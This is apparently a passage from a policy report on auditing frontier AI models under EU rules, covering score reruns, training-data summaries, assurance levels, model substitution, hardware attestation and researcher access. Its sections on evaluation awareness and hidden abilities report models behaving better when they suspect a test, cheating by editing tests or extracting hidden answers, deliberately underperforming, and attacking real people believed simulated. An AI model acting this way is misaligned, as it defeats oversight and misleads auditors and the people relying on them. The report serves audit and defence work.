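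Even a perfect copy of the test will rarely give the same score, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Suppose the California company reports that the October model solved 62 of 200 hacking tasks, or 31%, and the auditor's rerun gives 50, or 25%. If the two had used separate random sets of 200 tasks, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about nine percentage points, so the six-point difference would not prove that the company's score was wrong.

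If the company and the auditor test the model on the same 200 tasks, the auditor can compare the two runs task by task. For example, the model might solve 14 tasks only in the company's run and 2 only in the auditor's. If the conditions were identical, each of those 16 tasks was equally likely to go either way, and a split at least that uneven would happen about 0.4% of the time, so something other than chance probably explains the difference. A split of 30 to 18 could produce the same overall scores, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 11% of the time. In that case, the auditor should run more attempts before accusing anyone.

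A real difference does not show whether the auditor or the company is right. The auditor may have installed an older version of a tool, or the company may have corrected some tasks after publishing its score. The two sides should exchange logs and look for the cause before the auditor draws a conclusion. In the audit process that Brundage and colleagues describe, the company can correct factual errors in the draft, and the auditor keeps its objections on record so that readers can judge them.

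After the exact rerun, the auditor should change the conditions on purpose, for example by giving the model more time, better tools or differently worded instructions. The first rerun checks whether the company reported its test honestly. The later ones show whether it was a good test. A score that doubles when the model gets an extra hour means that the original result understated what a patient attacker could achieve, even though the company reported it accurately. (Models and companies can also distort results in ways that no rerun under the same conditions would reveal.)

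### Whether outsiders can verify a training-data summary

The public summary of training content is one of the few documents that anyone can check without permission once it is published. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. In August, Euractiv reported that many developers had still supplied only sketchy information or nothing.

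The researchers drew up 242 questions from the AI Office's template, which covers public and private datasets, material collected from the web, user data, synthetic data, and how the company dealt with copyright opt-outs and illegal content. They scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, gave important questions more weight, and turned the totals into grades for transparency and usefulness. One researcher scored each document and another checked the scores.

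They found five documents to grade. The best came from the Swiss AI Initiative, whose summary for its Apertus models scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. A "data summary" for Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. To a question on whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft had answered that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. (Microsoft had not labelled the file as the summary required by the Act, so the low score may partly reflect a document written for another purpose.)

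An auditor can use this method to find missing or evasive answers, but not false ones. The scoring leaves out questions that don't apply. Bria AI stated that it had trained its model only on licensed data, so it had little else to disclose, and it scored 95% for usefulness. The statement may well be true, but a company that made it falsely would have got the same score.

An outsider can catch a false statement about training data only by finding traces of that data in the model. The simplest method is to give the model the opening of a text and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces three pages of an obscure novel, it was almost certainly trained on a copy. But the copy could have come from a pirate library, a licensed archive or a fan's website, so this doesn't show which source the company left out. And if the model fails to continue the text, it may still have been trained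 on the novel without memorising it.

A subtler method, called membership inference, measures the probability a model assigns to a text. Models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on, so an unusually high probability suggests that the text was in the training data. These tests have often done little better than guessing on large language models, which may be trained on a document only once among trillions of words.

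How much a test result shows depends on the test's error rates. For example, a newspaper might check 1,000 of its articles with a test that flags half of the articles a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. If the model trained on none of them, the test will flag about 50. If it trained on 100, the test will flag about 95, of which 50 will be correct and 45 will be mistakes. In the second case, the newspaper would have good evidence that the model had trained on some of its articles, but there would be only a roughly even chance that any single flagged article was one of them.

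That conclusion depends on knowing the 5% error rate. To measure it, the newspaper needs similar articles that the model certainly didn't train on. Articles published after training ended qualify, but they mention new people and events, which the model predicts poorly whether or not it trained on the older articles. The test may then look accurate when it is only separating old news from new. An auditor should distrust any error rate that comes from comparing texts of different ages.

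Planted text avoids this problem. Before training starts, a publisher generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one chosen at random on its website and keeps the other 999 secret. Later, it measures the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model never trained on the published string, that string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, so nobody has to guess the error rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors plant data in their test sets so that they can later detect whether a model has trained on them. The method works only for people who prepared in advance, and a single string on one page may have no measurable effect on the model.

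An outsider can sometimes show that a summary omits something, but showing that it is complete requires the company's own records. An auditor inside the California company could compare the summary with the list of files that the training software read, then trace the largest files back to a licence, a download or a crawl. Even a complete summary would leave out a good deal. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that rules in the EU and California do not reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shape AI systems. A summary might disclose that the company crawled a medical forum without explaining why it kept the posts about overdoses.

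### How confident a conclusion may be

Two auditors can both write "we found no evidence that the company misreported its tests" after doing very different amounts of work. One may have read the Model Report and asked a few questions, while the other repeated the tests and interviewed the engineers. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this difference visible. (The access levels AL1 to AL3 in the previous section describe what an evaluator may see. These levels describe how far readers can rely on the conclusion.)

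| Level | Time and rough cost | Basis for the conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Tests through an API, plus the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Mostly direct evidence, including repeated tests and staff interviews | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; skilled fraud |
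| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Access to all models and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Verified hardware, secure logs and several independent teams | Evasion methods unknown even to specialists |

Brundage and colleagues give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 immediately achievable. If companies and auditors invested in the higher levels, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that test frontier models,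 including METR and Apollo Research, and would presumably get more work if companies followed this advice. That is a reason to look critically at the recommendation to audit more, but it hardly affects the descriptions of what each level can miss.

The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 matters most for the checks in this section. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value and would probably not notice if the company reported only the best of four test runs. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the tests and examines the records behind them, which should expose careless work and selective reporting. Neither level offers much protection against a company determined to deceive, because an auditor who has never seen a full account of the company's computing can't rule out an undisclosed, more dangerous second model.

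An AAL-1 check would not count as an audit under some professional standards, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone commissioning a check of the October model should agree on the assurance level with the auditor before discussing the price. With $400,000 and six weeks, it would be a mistake to promise conclusions about how the whole company manages risk.

The wording of the auditor's conclusion should match the level of the audit. After three weeks with an API, the auditor could write that tests of a named version between two dates produced no evidence that it could carry out a certain kind of attack. After several months and a successful rerun, the auditor could add that the company's reported scores are accurate for the tests in the sample. Neither level would support a claim that the model is safe.

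Conclusions also need an expiry condition. Brundage and colleagues propose that each one specify the model version, the safeguards and how the company distributes the model, and lapse when any of these changes materially. Conclusions about the October model with its filters on would lapse if the company switched them off for business customers in January. Without such a condition, the company could keep quoting the audit for years.

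### State of the art and acceptable risk

An auditor can repeat a test exactly and still not know whether it was the right test. Signatories must use "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations, and the Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. The minimum therefore depends on what the regulated companies agree on, and nobody keeps an official list of what goes beyond best practice.

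Research offers more guidance on testing for some risks than for others. In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) described cybersecurity testing as quite mature and the testing of harmful manipulation as still at an early stage. The study cited a survey of 144 safety evaluations, of which many were very narrow and many used questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. A company could reasonably use an established benchmark for cyberattacks but might have to create one for manipulation, in which case the auditor would be judging a method that had not been used before.

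The Code does at least require signatories to keep track of why they chose a particular method, so that they can explain it to the AI Office on request. The auditor can examine that explanation by asking which alternatives the company considered, whether independent researchers had found weaknesses in the chosen test, and whether a better one appeared before release. If a competitor was already using a harder version of the same test in August, familiarity with the old version is a poor reason for using it in October.

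More guidance is gradually being published. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, and gives a detailed checklist for the measure that most needs clarifying. An auditor could use it to check whether the person monitoring risk at the California company also runs product development, which the Code's model arrangement rules out. Comparable detail for the rest of the Code would help a great deal. In January, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted set of criteria for auditing frontier AI that was detailed enough to use.

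Better science would not settle how much risk is acceptable, so this gap differs from the others. Under the Code, each signatory sets its own criteria. It must define measurable risk tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one the model hasn't reached, and explain why staying within them keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that its tests understated the model's abilities.

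That margin gives an auditor something to check. For example, the California company might decide that the risk of cyberattacks becomes unacceptable if the model can break into a simulated company network on 20% of attempts. If the model succeeds in 17 of 100 attempts, the company might conclude that it is below the limit. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 26%, so the true rate could easily be above 20%. The auditor can say that the evidence doesn't support the company's conclusion without judging whether 20% was a sensible limit.

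The auditor can also question the limit itself. If the company justified 20% by assuming that defenders would notice most attacks, the auditor can look for evidence of that. Even if the assumption holds, people may still disagree about whether society should accept a certain chance of a serious attack in return for a useful product. An auditor has no special authority to settle that disagreement, so the report should set out the company's limit, the reasons for it and the likely consequences if those reasons are wrong.

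The Commission can go further and find a breach of Article 55 even if a company stayed within its own limits. Martino Lena thinks it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set safety standards while the technology is changing so fast. This objection has some merit, since a numerical limit set in 2024 would probably look odd today. But if companies set every limit themselves, Google and OpenAI could test equally capable models equally well and reach opposite conclusions about whether to release them, and an auditor could confirm that both had followed the rules.

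## Why a test may not show how the model behaves in use

Even if an auditor's rerun exactly matches the California company's scores, customers may get a model that behaves differently. The model may have detected that it was being tested, or the company may be serving customers a different model. Determined users may draw out more of the model's abilities than the testers did. The company may also have changed the model, its tools or its filters since the test. Fixing one of these problems often does not help with the others.

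### When the model recognises a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before Anthropic released the model. The early version considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

That figure alone is little evidence of how the model behaves. A test result is misleading only if the model behaves differently because it has identified the task as a possible test. If the model does exactly what it would have done anyway, the result is still valid.

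Take a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 10% of tasks when it suspects nothing and in 0.5% when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in a share *s* of tasks, its overall rate of misconduct is

*s* × 0.5% + (1 − *s*) × 10%.

During the audit, the model suspects a test 96% of the time, and the auditor sees misconduct in 0.88% of tasks. In ordinary use, the model suspects a test 10% of the time, and the misconduct rate is 9.05%. The audit therefore understates misconduct about tenfold, even though the auditor counted correctly. The two rates would be equal if suspicion did not affect the model's conduct.

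The auditor could try to count only the runs in which the model did not suspect a test. Out of 1,000 runs, about 40 would qualify, and about four of those would contain misconduct. That gives the right rate, 10%, but with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 24%. The auditor would also have to identify those 40 runs, which is hard because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

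Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real chats and coding sessions. They measured how often a model would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the models scored between 76% and 89%. GPT-5.2 separated the two much more clearly in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of its judgements seemed to rest on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

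The evidence is mixed on how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does during a task. Some models behave better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was in a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls this result tentative because it came from a few days' work on a single task. But in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), Apollo Research's chief executive also reported that covert misconduct rose when researchers removed a model's awareness of the test and fell when they added it.

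In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six other models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

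A model may also misbehave because it believes no real people are involved. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

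An auditor therefore can't assume that the true rate of misconduct is higher than the measured one. The auditor has to ask the company how much recognizing a test changes the result, and in which direction, and the company may not know. Anthropic's reviewers linked test recognition to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave almost no estimate of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done.

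When a model voices less suspicion that it is being tested, it may suspect less, or it may just write less about what it suspects. Apollo Research found stated suspicion in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, against 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, the trade site Forkast reported. OpenAI faced a similar ambiguity with its o3 model. In one test about falsifying records, reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% of samples to 2.7% between a late stage of training and release, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had just stopped putting that reasoning into words.

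### Tests built from real conversations

The best available remedy is to build the test from real use. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed this, removed identifying information and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI ran the same grader on real traffic to check how well the test had predicted the model's behaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

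The forecasts were useful but rough. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Its largest error for GPT-5.4 was on how often the model used the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The method forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

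An outside laboratory can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's private data. That is surprisingly good for forecasts based on old conversations with weaker models, but the result may not hold for agents that run programs or for models from other companies.

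This method works best for common misbehaviour. Very few real conversations give a model a chance to break into a bank. An auditor therefore still needs artificial tests for severe and unusual cases, and a model recognises those tests most easily.

With white-box access, researchers can also look for a signal in the model's activations that separates tests from real use, weaken or strengthen it, and see whether the model's behavior changes. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a signal in all six models it examined. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. But those researchers knew which difference to look for because they had trained it into the model. If an auditor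 tries this on the October model and sees no change, the auditor can't tell whether the model's suspicion that it is being tested has no effect on its behavior or the adjustment missed that suspicion.

If neither approach is available, the auditor should treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good conduct in a test that the model recognised deserves less weight, and sometimes the auditor should draw no conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

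### Whether customers get the tested model

A provider can serve a different model from the one the auditor tested without meaning to deceive anyone. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that sends requests to a less busy variant when its servers are full. A provider may also quantise the model, storing its weights less precisely, to save money.

Sometimes the company discloses that it switches models. When Claude Fable 5 receives a question on certain risky topics, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Vetted customers can use the same underlying model with fewer safeguards under the name Mythos 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of the next versions, in which Fable 5.1 scored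 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on a programming benchmark because of its cybersecurity safeguards. On paddo's reading of the company's safety report, every successful attack in one set of tests got through on the fallback model, so an auditor who tested only the main model would have missed them all.

In the best-known case of a mismatch, in April 2025, Meta took second place on LMArena with an "experimental" version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. LMArena ranks models by people's votes between anonymous answers. Developers who chose the model for its ranking would have downloaded a different version, which ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, but LMArena changed its rules and said Meta should have made the customisation clearer.

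### Comparing two APIs

An auditor can look for a substitution by comparing answers from two APIs, one known to run the audited model and one that customers use. The same prompt rarely produces the same answer twice, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many answers.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses ranks to compare the customer API with a reference model. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the customer API and, say, 99 from the reference model. The auditor scores each answer, for example by its probability under the reference model, and notes where the customer API's answer ranks among the 100. If both APIs run the same model, every rank is equally likely, so over 500 prompts about 50 of the customer API's answers should fall in the lowest ten places. If 120 do, the two APIs differ in some way.

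The newest tests are cheap. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) needed a few hundred requests to detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers. The test took a few minutes of computing and cents in API fees. An honest provider may use different chips or software, which slightly alters the answers, so a test that is too sensitive will wrongly flag honest providers. Mei and colleagues' test stayed within their limit for false alarms on all 26 honest services they tried.

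The smaller the share of requests sent to another model, the more requests a test needs to detect it. For a test that compares averages, a share ten times smaller needs about 100 times as many, so 300 would become 30,000. If only requests on one subject go to another model, a general set of prompts may miss the switch. A positive test also doesn't show what changed, since a new system prompt or a compressed model can produce the same result as a full replacement.

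The larger difficulty is that API-TAIL needs a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer to score the answers. That is easy if the company has published the weights, but the California company hasn't. Its auditor would have to compare the customer API with a frozen version that the company also runs, and the two would match even if the company served the same wrong model on both. A provider could also recognise the auditor's requests and treat them better than a customer's. The auditor should therefore send requests through ordinary customer accounts, at different times and unannounced.

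### Proof of which model ran

Hardware can provide more direct evidence. Some processors can produce an attestation, a signed record of the software they are running. For the October model, a check would work like this:

1. The company gives the auditor a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the weights, filters and system prompt that the auditor tested.
2. When a server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software it loads. That software then computes hashes of the weights and the other files.
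3. The auditor sends a new random number. The chip signs it together with the hashes, using a secret key linked to the manufacturer, so the company can't reuse an old record.
4. The auditor verifies the signature and compares the hashes. The signed record also includes the key that encrypts the connection, which ties the answers to that server.

The same procedure can let others verify an evaluation. The server would run the test and sign the score along with the model's hash, and a customer could later check that the API runs a model with the same hash. This would link the test to the model on sale, which a secure enclave alone does not do.

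The record covers only what the software measures. If the company puts a filter or router in front of the server and leaves it out of the record, customers may get answers that never came from the attested model. The auditor also has to trust the chip manufacturer and the physical security of the data centre. In October 2025 researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with current Intel and AMD processors, in an attack called TEE.fail. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which the company under audit usually has.

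Running a model in a chip's protected mode adds little cost. In 2024 benchmarks of a single Nvidia H100, the mode slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The bigger expense is rebuilding the software that serves a frontier model across many chips so that every relevant part appears in the record.

A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the hardware. The company commits to one set of weights and then, for a given answer, computes a proof that those weights produced it. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the weights, but producing it is slow. A 2024 method called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and frontier models are much larger and may write thousands of tokens per answer.

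Proving every answer would be far too expensive, but spot checks might be affordable. The company would commit to a log of all its answers, and the auditor would then choose which ones the company had to prove. Checking about 300 randomly chosen answers would give a 95% chance of catching a substitution that affected 1% of them. The auditor would still have to compare the log with what customers actually received.

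A proof of this kind does not show that a model is safe. In the case of Llama 4, it would have shown which version received the votes, but not whether the votes measured anything useful.

### Abilities that testers do not find

Outside testers may have four weeks with the October model, while its users will have months, and some of them will build tools nobody had thought of in October. Small improvements in each step compound in tasks with many steps. In a hypothetical attack that needs five steps, a model that completes each step 60% of the time succeeds in about 8% of attempts. If a better tool raises each step to 85%, the model succeeds in about 44% of attempts, even though its weights haven't changed.

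Testers' decisions also affect the result. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release, OpenAI provided the model's full reasoning text, a guide to the software that connects the model to its tools, and a version without some of its safeguards. METR still found that its measurement of ability depended heavily on how it dealt with the model's cheating. The model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same tools, in one case by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Testers who count such runs as successes may overstate the model's programming ability, while those who count them as failures may understate what it can do when it solves a task honestly, and they also overlook its skill at finding faults.

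A model might also underperform deliberately. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found models could do this when prompted, but had no evidence that they tried it spontaneously. One of OpenAI's tests falls between these two cases. In it, o3 was given no goal but learned that a high score would prevent its release, and the released version misbehaved in 10.8% of samples. The scenario gave the model an obvious reason to do badly, so the result isn't evidence that models hide their abilities in ordinary tests. But a company's real safety rules can create a similar incentive if a high score means more restrictions, and the model may have read about those rules.

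In December 2025 AISI published a study of ten methods for detecting deliberate underperformance. One team prepared a set of models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them but could not do so reliably. Training on correct solutions brought out the hidden ability, but it sometimes also improved models that had not been underperforming, so improvement after training is weak evidence that a model was holding back. The training is still a good way to measure what a model can do, which is usually what the auditor wants to know.

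Fine-tuning access is therefore the best way to find an ability that the model already has but a test misses. The auditor should also increase the time and computing budget in stages and report every score. If the October model solves 31% of tasks with one hour per task, 38% with four hours and 45% with sixteen, the score is still rising, and the report should describe 45% as a minimum. If the last two scores are instead 38% and 39%, a longer run is less likely to raise the score much, though a new tool still could.

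A test cannot include tools that users build after it is run. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. That is one reason for the Code's safety margin and for repeating the tests when better methods appear.

### What should trigger a new check

Even a perfect test describes a model only as it was on the day of the test, and a single release can change many things. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model had stronger cybersecurity abilities than Fable 5, and its safeguards blocked fewer harmless requests. It would also look for vulnerabilities in source code for any customer. Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, a first for an Anthropic model. The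 institute therefore had only its results for Mythos 5 when Mythos 5.1 went on sale.

A model's behaviour can also change between releases. Williams and colleagues tracked misbehaviour in ChatGPT over several months. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Updates to the system prompt and other adjustments may explain part of this variation, but customers experience it whatever the cause.

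Repeating the whole audit after every adjustment would be wasteful. The auditor and the company can agree in advance which changes call for which tests:

| Change | What to check again |
| --- | --- |
| New weights, including from fine-tuning | Abilities, conduct and safeguards |
| New tool or permission, such as running programs on a customer's server | Abilities and conduct with that tool |
| Looser filter, or an exemption for some customers | Safeguards, as those customers meet them |
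| New system prompt | Conduct, on a sample of realistic tasks |
| New fallback model or routing rule | Every model that can now answer, and the rule itself |
| Compressed weights or new serving hardware | A short comparison with the audited version, then more if it differs |
| Published weights, or fine-tuning offered to customers | Abilities without safeguards, and whether any safeguard survives retraining |
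| A public method that defeats the filters or draws out more ability | The tests that the method affects |
| A serious incident, or misconduct well above the forecast | The conclusion that the new evidence contradicts |

The last two rows matter because a conclusion can become outdated even if the model hasn't changed. In the Fable 5.1 safety report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.

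"Well above the forecast" should be defined as a number. Most of OpenAI's forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, so a company with similar methods could investigate any kind of misconduct that occurs more than five times as often as predicted. The browser habit, at 21 times the forecast, would have met that threshold. For something as serious as an attempt to copy the model's weights, one confirmed case should be enough to start an investigation.

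The company also has to tell the auditor about changes. Attestation would help because any change to a measured file changes the hash. Without attestation, the auditor can cheaply compare the customer API with the audited version every month.

### Which failures the remedies can cure

| Failure | White-box access | Proof of which model ran | Monitoring of real use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model recognises the test | Partly, by testing whether recognition changes its conduct | No | Partly, for misconduct that is common and visible |
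| Customers get another model | No, unless access extends to the servers they use | Yes, for every component in the record | Weakly, through unexplained shifts in behaviour |
| Testers draw out too little ability | Partly, through fine-tuning and work on activations | No | Partly, once a user has shown the ability |
| Something changes after the test | No | It reveals the change but not its effect | Yes, for effects that are common and visible |

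Substitution is the easiest of the four problems to fix. The auditor of the October model could start statistical comparisons immediately and ask for attestation when the company next rebuilds its servers. The remaining risk would be that a dishonest company with physical control of the hardware could defeat these checks.

White-box work costs far more, but it is worth paying for if the case for selling the model depends on how well it behaves in tests that it recognises as tests.

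Monitoring is the only remedy that observes actual customers, and it is the hardest to do thoroughly. Anthropic's first search for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases, but it missed a group of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of roughly 481 million transcripts, of which 9.2 million needed a closer look by a Claude model. The second search found no further incident of similar severity, but it mostly covered transcripts from the company's own tests and training, which Anthropic could read freely. Customers' conversations are private, and OpenAI's forecasting study left out business accounts and API traffic, where an agent may have access to valuable systems.

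Monitoring is also getting harder. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. If a model hides its misconduct well, a low rate of misconduct in the logs may be as misleading as a low rate in the test.

None of these methods handles rare, severe misconduct well. Realistic conversations seldom provoke it, a model may recognise the artificial tests that do, and monitoring may find it only after someone has been harmed. Until white-box methods improve, the auditor has to leave open in the conclusion whether the model would behave this way in use, and the company needs safeguards that would still work if the model behaved worse in use than in tests.

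## Access for researchers whom no authority has appointed

A university group in Warsaw suspects that the California company's October model cheats when it works as an agent, for example by editing a test so that its broken program passes. The Commission has not appointed the group, and the company has not engaged it. The group can still study the model, but what it can learn depends on which of these routes are open.

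| Route | Who can use it | What they can examine | Who can refuse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public material | Anyone | Users' complaints, published documents, weights if the company has released them | Nobody |
| Customer account | Anyone who pays and accepts the terms of use | Answers from the version on sale | The company, by closing the account |
| Measure 3.5 of the Code | Evaluators whom a signatory selects | The most capable version on sale, its reasoning text and a version with few safeguards | The company, under criteria it must publish |
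| Public data under the DSA | Researchers at universities and non-profits | What any visitor can see on a very large platform or search engine | The company, at the risk of a fine |
| Internal data under the DSA | Researchers whom a national regulator has vetted | Data about the service's systemic risks | The regulator, after hearing the company's objections |

### The gap in the AI Act

The AI Act gives the Warsaw group no right to see the model or its data. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) compares the Act with the DSA and finds that only the DSA gives vetted researchers access. The paper uses "third-party audit" only for work by people who have no contract with the developer, such as academics, journalists and civil society groups. By that definition, an evaluator that signs an access agreement is no longer a third party, even if it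 takes no fee.

The main argument for giving these researchers access is that they often look for harm that rule-makers did not anticipate, whereas a compliance check compares a product with an existing rule. They need access to do this, and researchers tend to study what they can easily access. Twitter became the most studied social network because its API used to be open to everyone, not necessarily because it was the most harmful.

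The paper has two limitations for frontier models. Its minimum demand is access to high-risk systems, so researchers would get access to a hiring tool before the October model. It also doesn't cover audits by regulators. The Commission's power to examine a model under Article 92 fills part of that gap, but the Commission decides what to ask and doesn't have to publish the answers.

The Omnibus has since amended the Act, but it added no right for researchers to examine general-purpose models. The two developments that help them are outside the Act: signatories to the Code of Practice now promise some evaluators free access, and the DSA now covers one chatbot.

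### What Measure 3.5 promises

Measure 3.5 of the Code, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, is about monitoring a model after its release. A signatory must give "an adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to three things:

- the version on the market that is most capable with regard to the risk in question;
- that version's reasoning text, if it has any;
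- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards against that risk, such as a helpful-only version, with its reasoning text if available.

The company can provide access through an API, on its premises, on hardware it supplies or by publishing the weights. Free access matters a great deal to a university because, at a hypothetical price of €20 per million tokens, a study that uses a billion tokens would cost €20,000.

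The company must publish suitable criteria for assessing applications, so the Warsaw group can apply without waiting for an invitation. If the company rejects the group, it can check whether it met the criteria, but the measure provides no appeal. The criteria, the number of evaluators and the security measures may differ for each kind of access. For example, a company could admit thirty groups to the version on sale and only three to the helpful-only version.

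"Adequate" is not defined as a number, so a company might argue that two evaluators are enough. For evaluators who work inside companies, the AI Evaluator Forum asks for several organisations across the main areas of risk and wants companies to encourage them to explain where their conclusions differ. That would be a sensible reading of "adequate" here too, since a single laboratory's mistake would otherwise go unnoticed. The duty does not apply to a risk if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, the same exemption that applies to outside evaluations before release.

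The company may use the evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It may not train its models on their inputs or outputs without express permission.

Signatories also promise not to take "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing what they find. A lawsuit would be legal retaliation, and closing an account would be technical. The promise holds as long as the evaluators meet five conditions:

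1. They do not deliberately disrupt the model's availability, unless the company has expressly allowed it.
2. They do not deliberately access, change or use confidential user data in breach of EU law. If they come across such data, they collect only what they need, keep it to themselves and delete it as soon as the law allows.
3. They do not deliberately use their access for anything that poses a significant risk to public safety and security.
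4. They do not use their findings to threaten the company, its users or others. Publishing on a timetable agreed in advance does not count as a threat.
5. They follow the company's public procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities.

The fifth condition could have given the company a veto, so the Code does not let the procedure delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after the company learns of the findings. If the Warsaw group reports a way past the model's filters on Monday 1 February 2027, it should be free to publish by the middle of March. A dated written report would show when the period began more clearly than a conversation at a conference.

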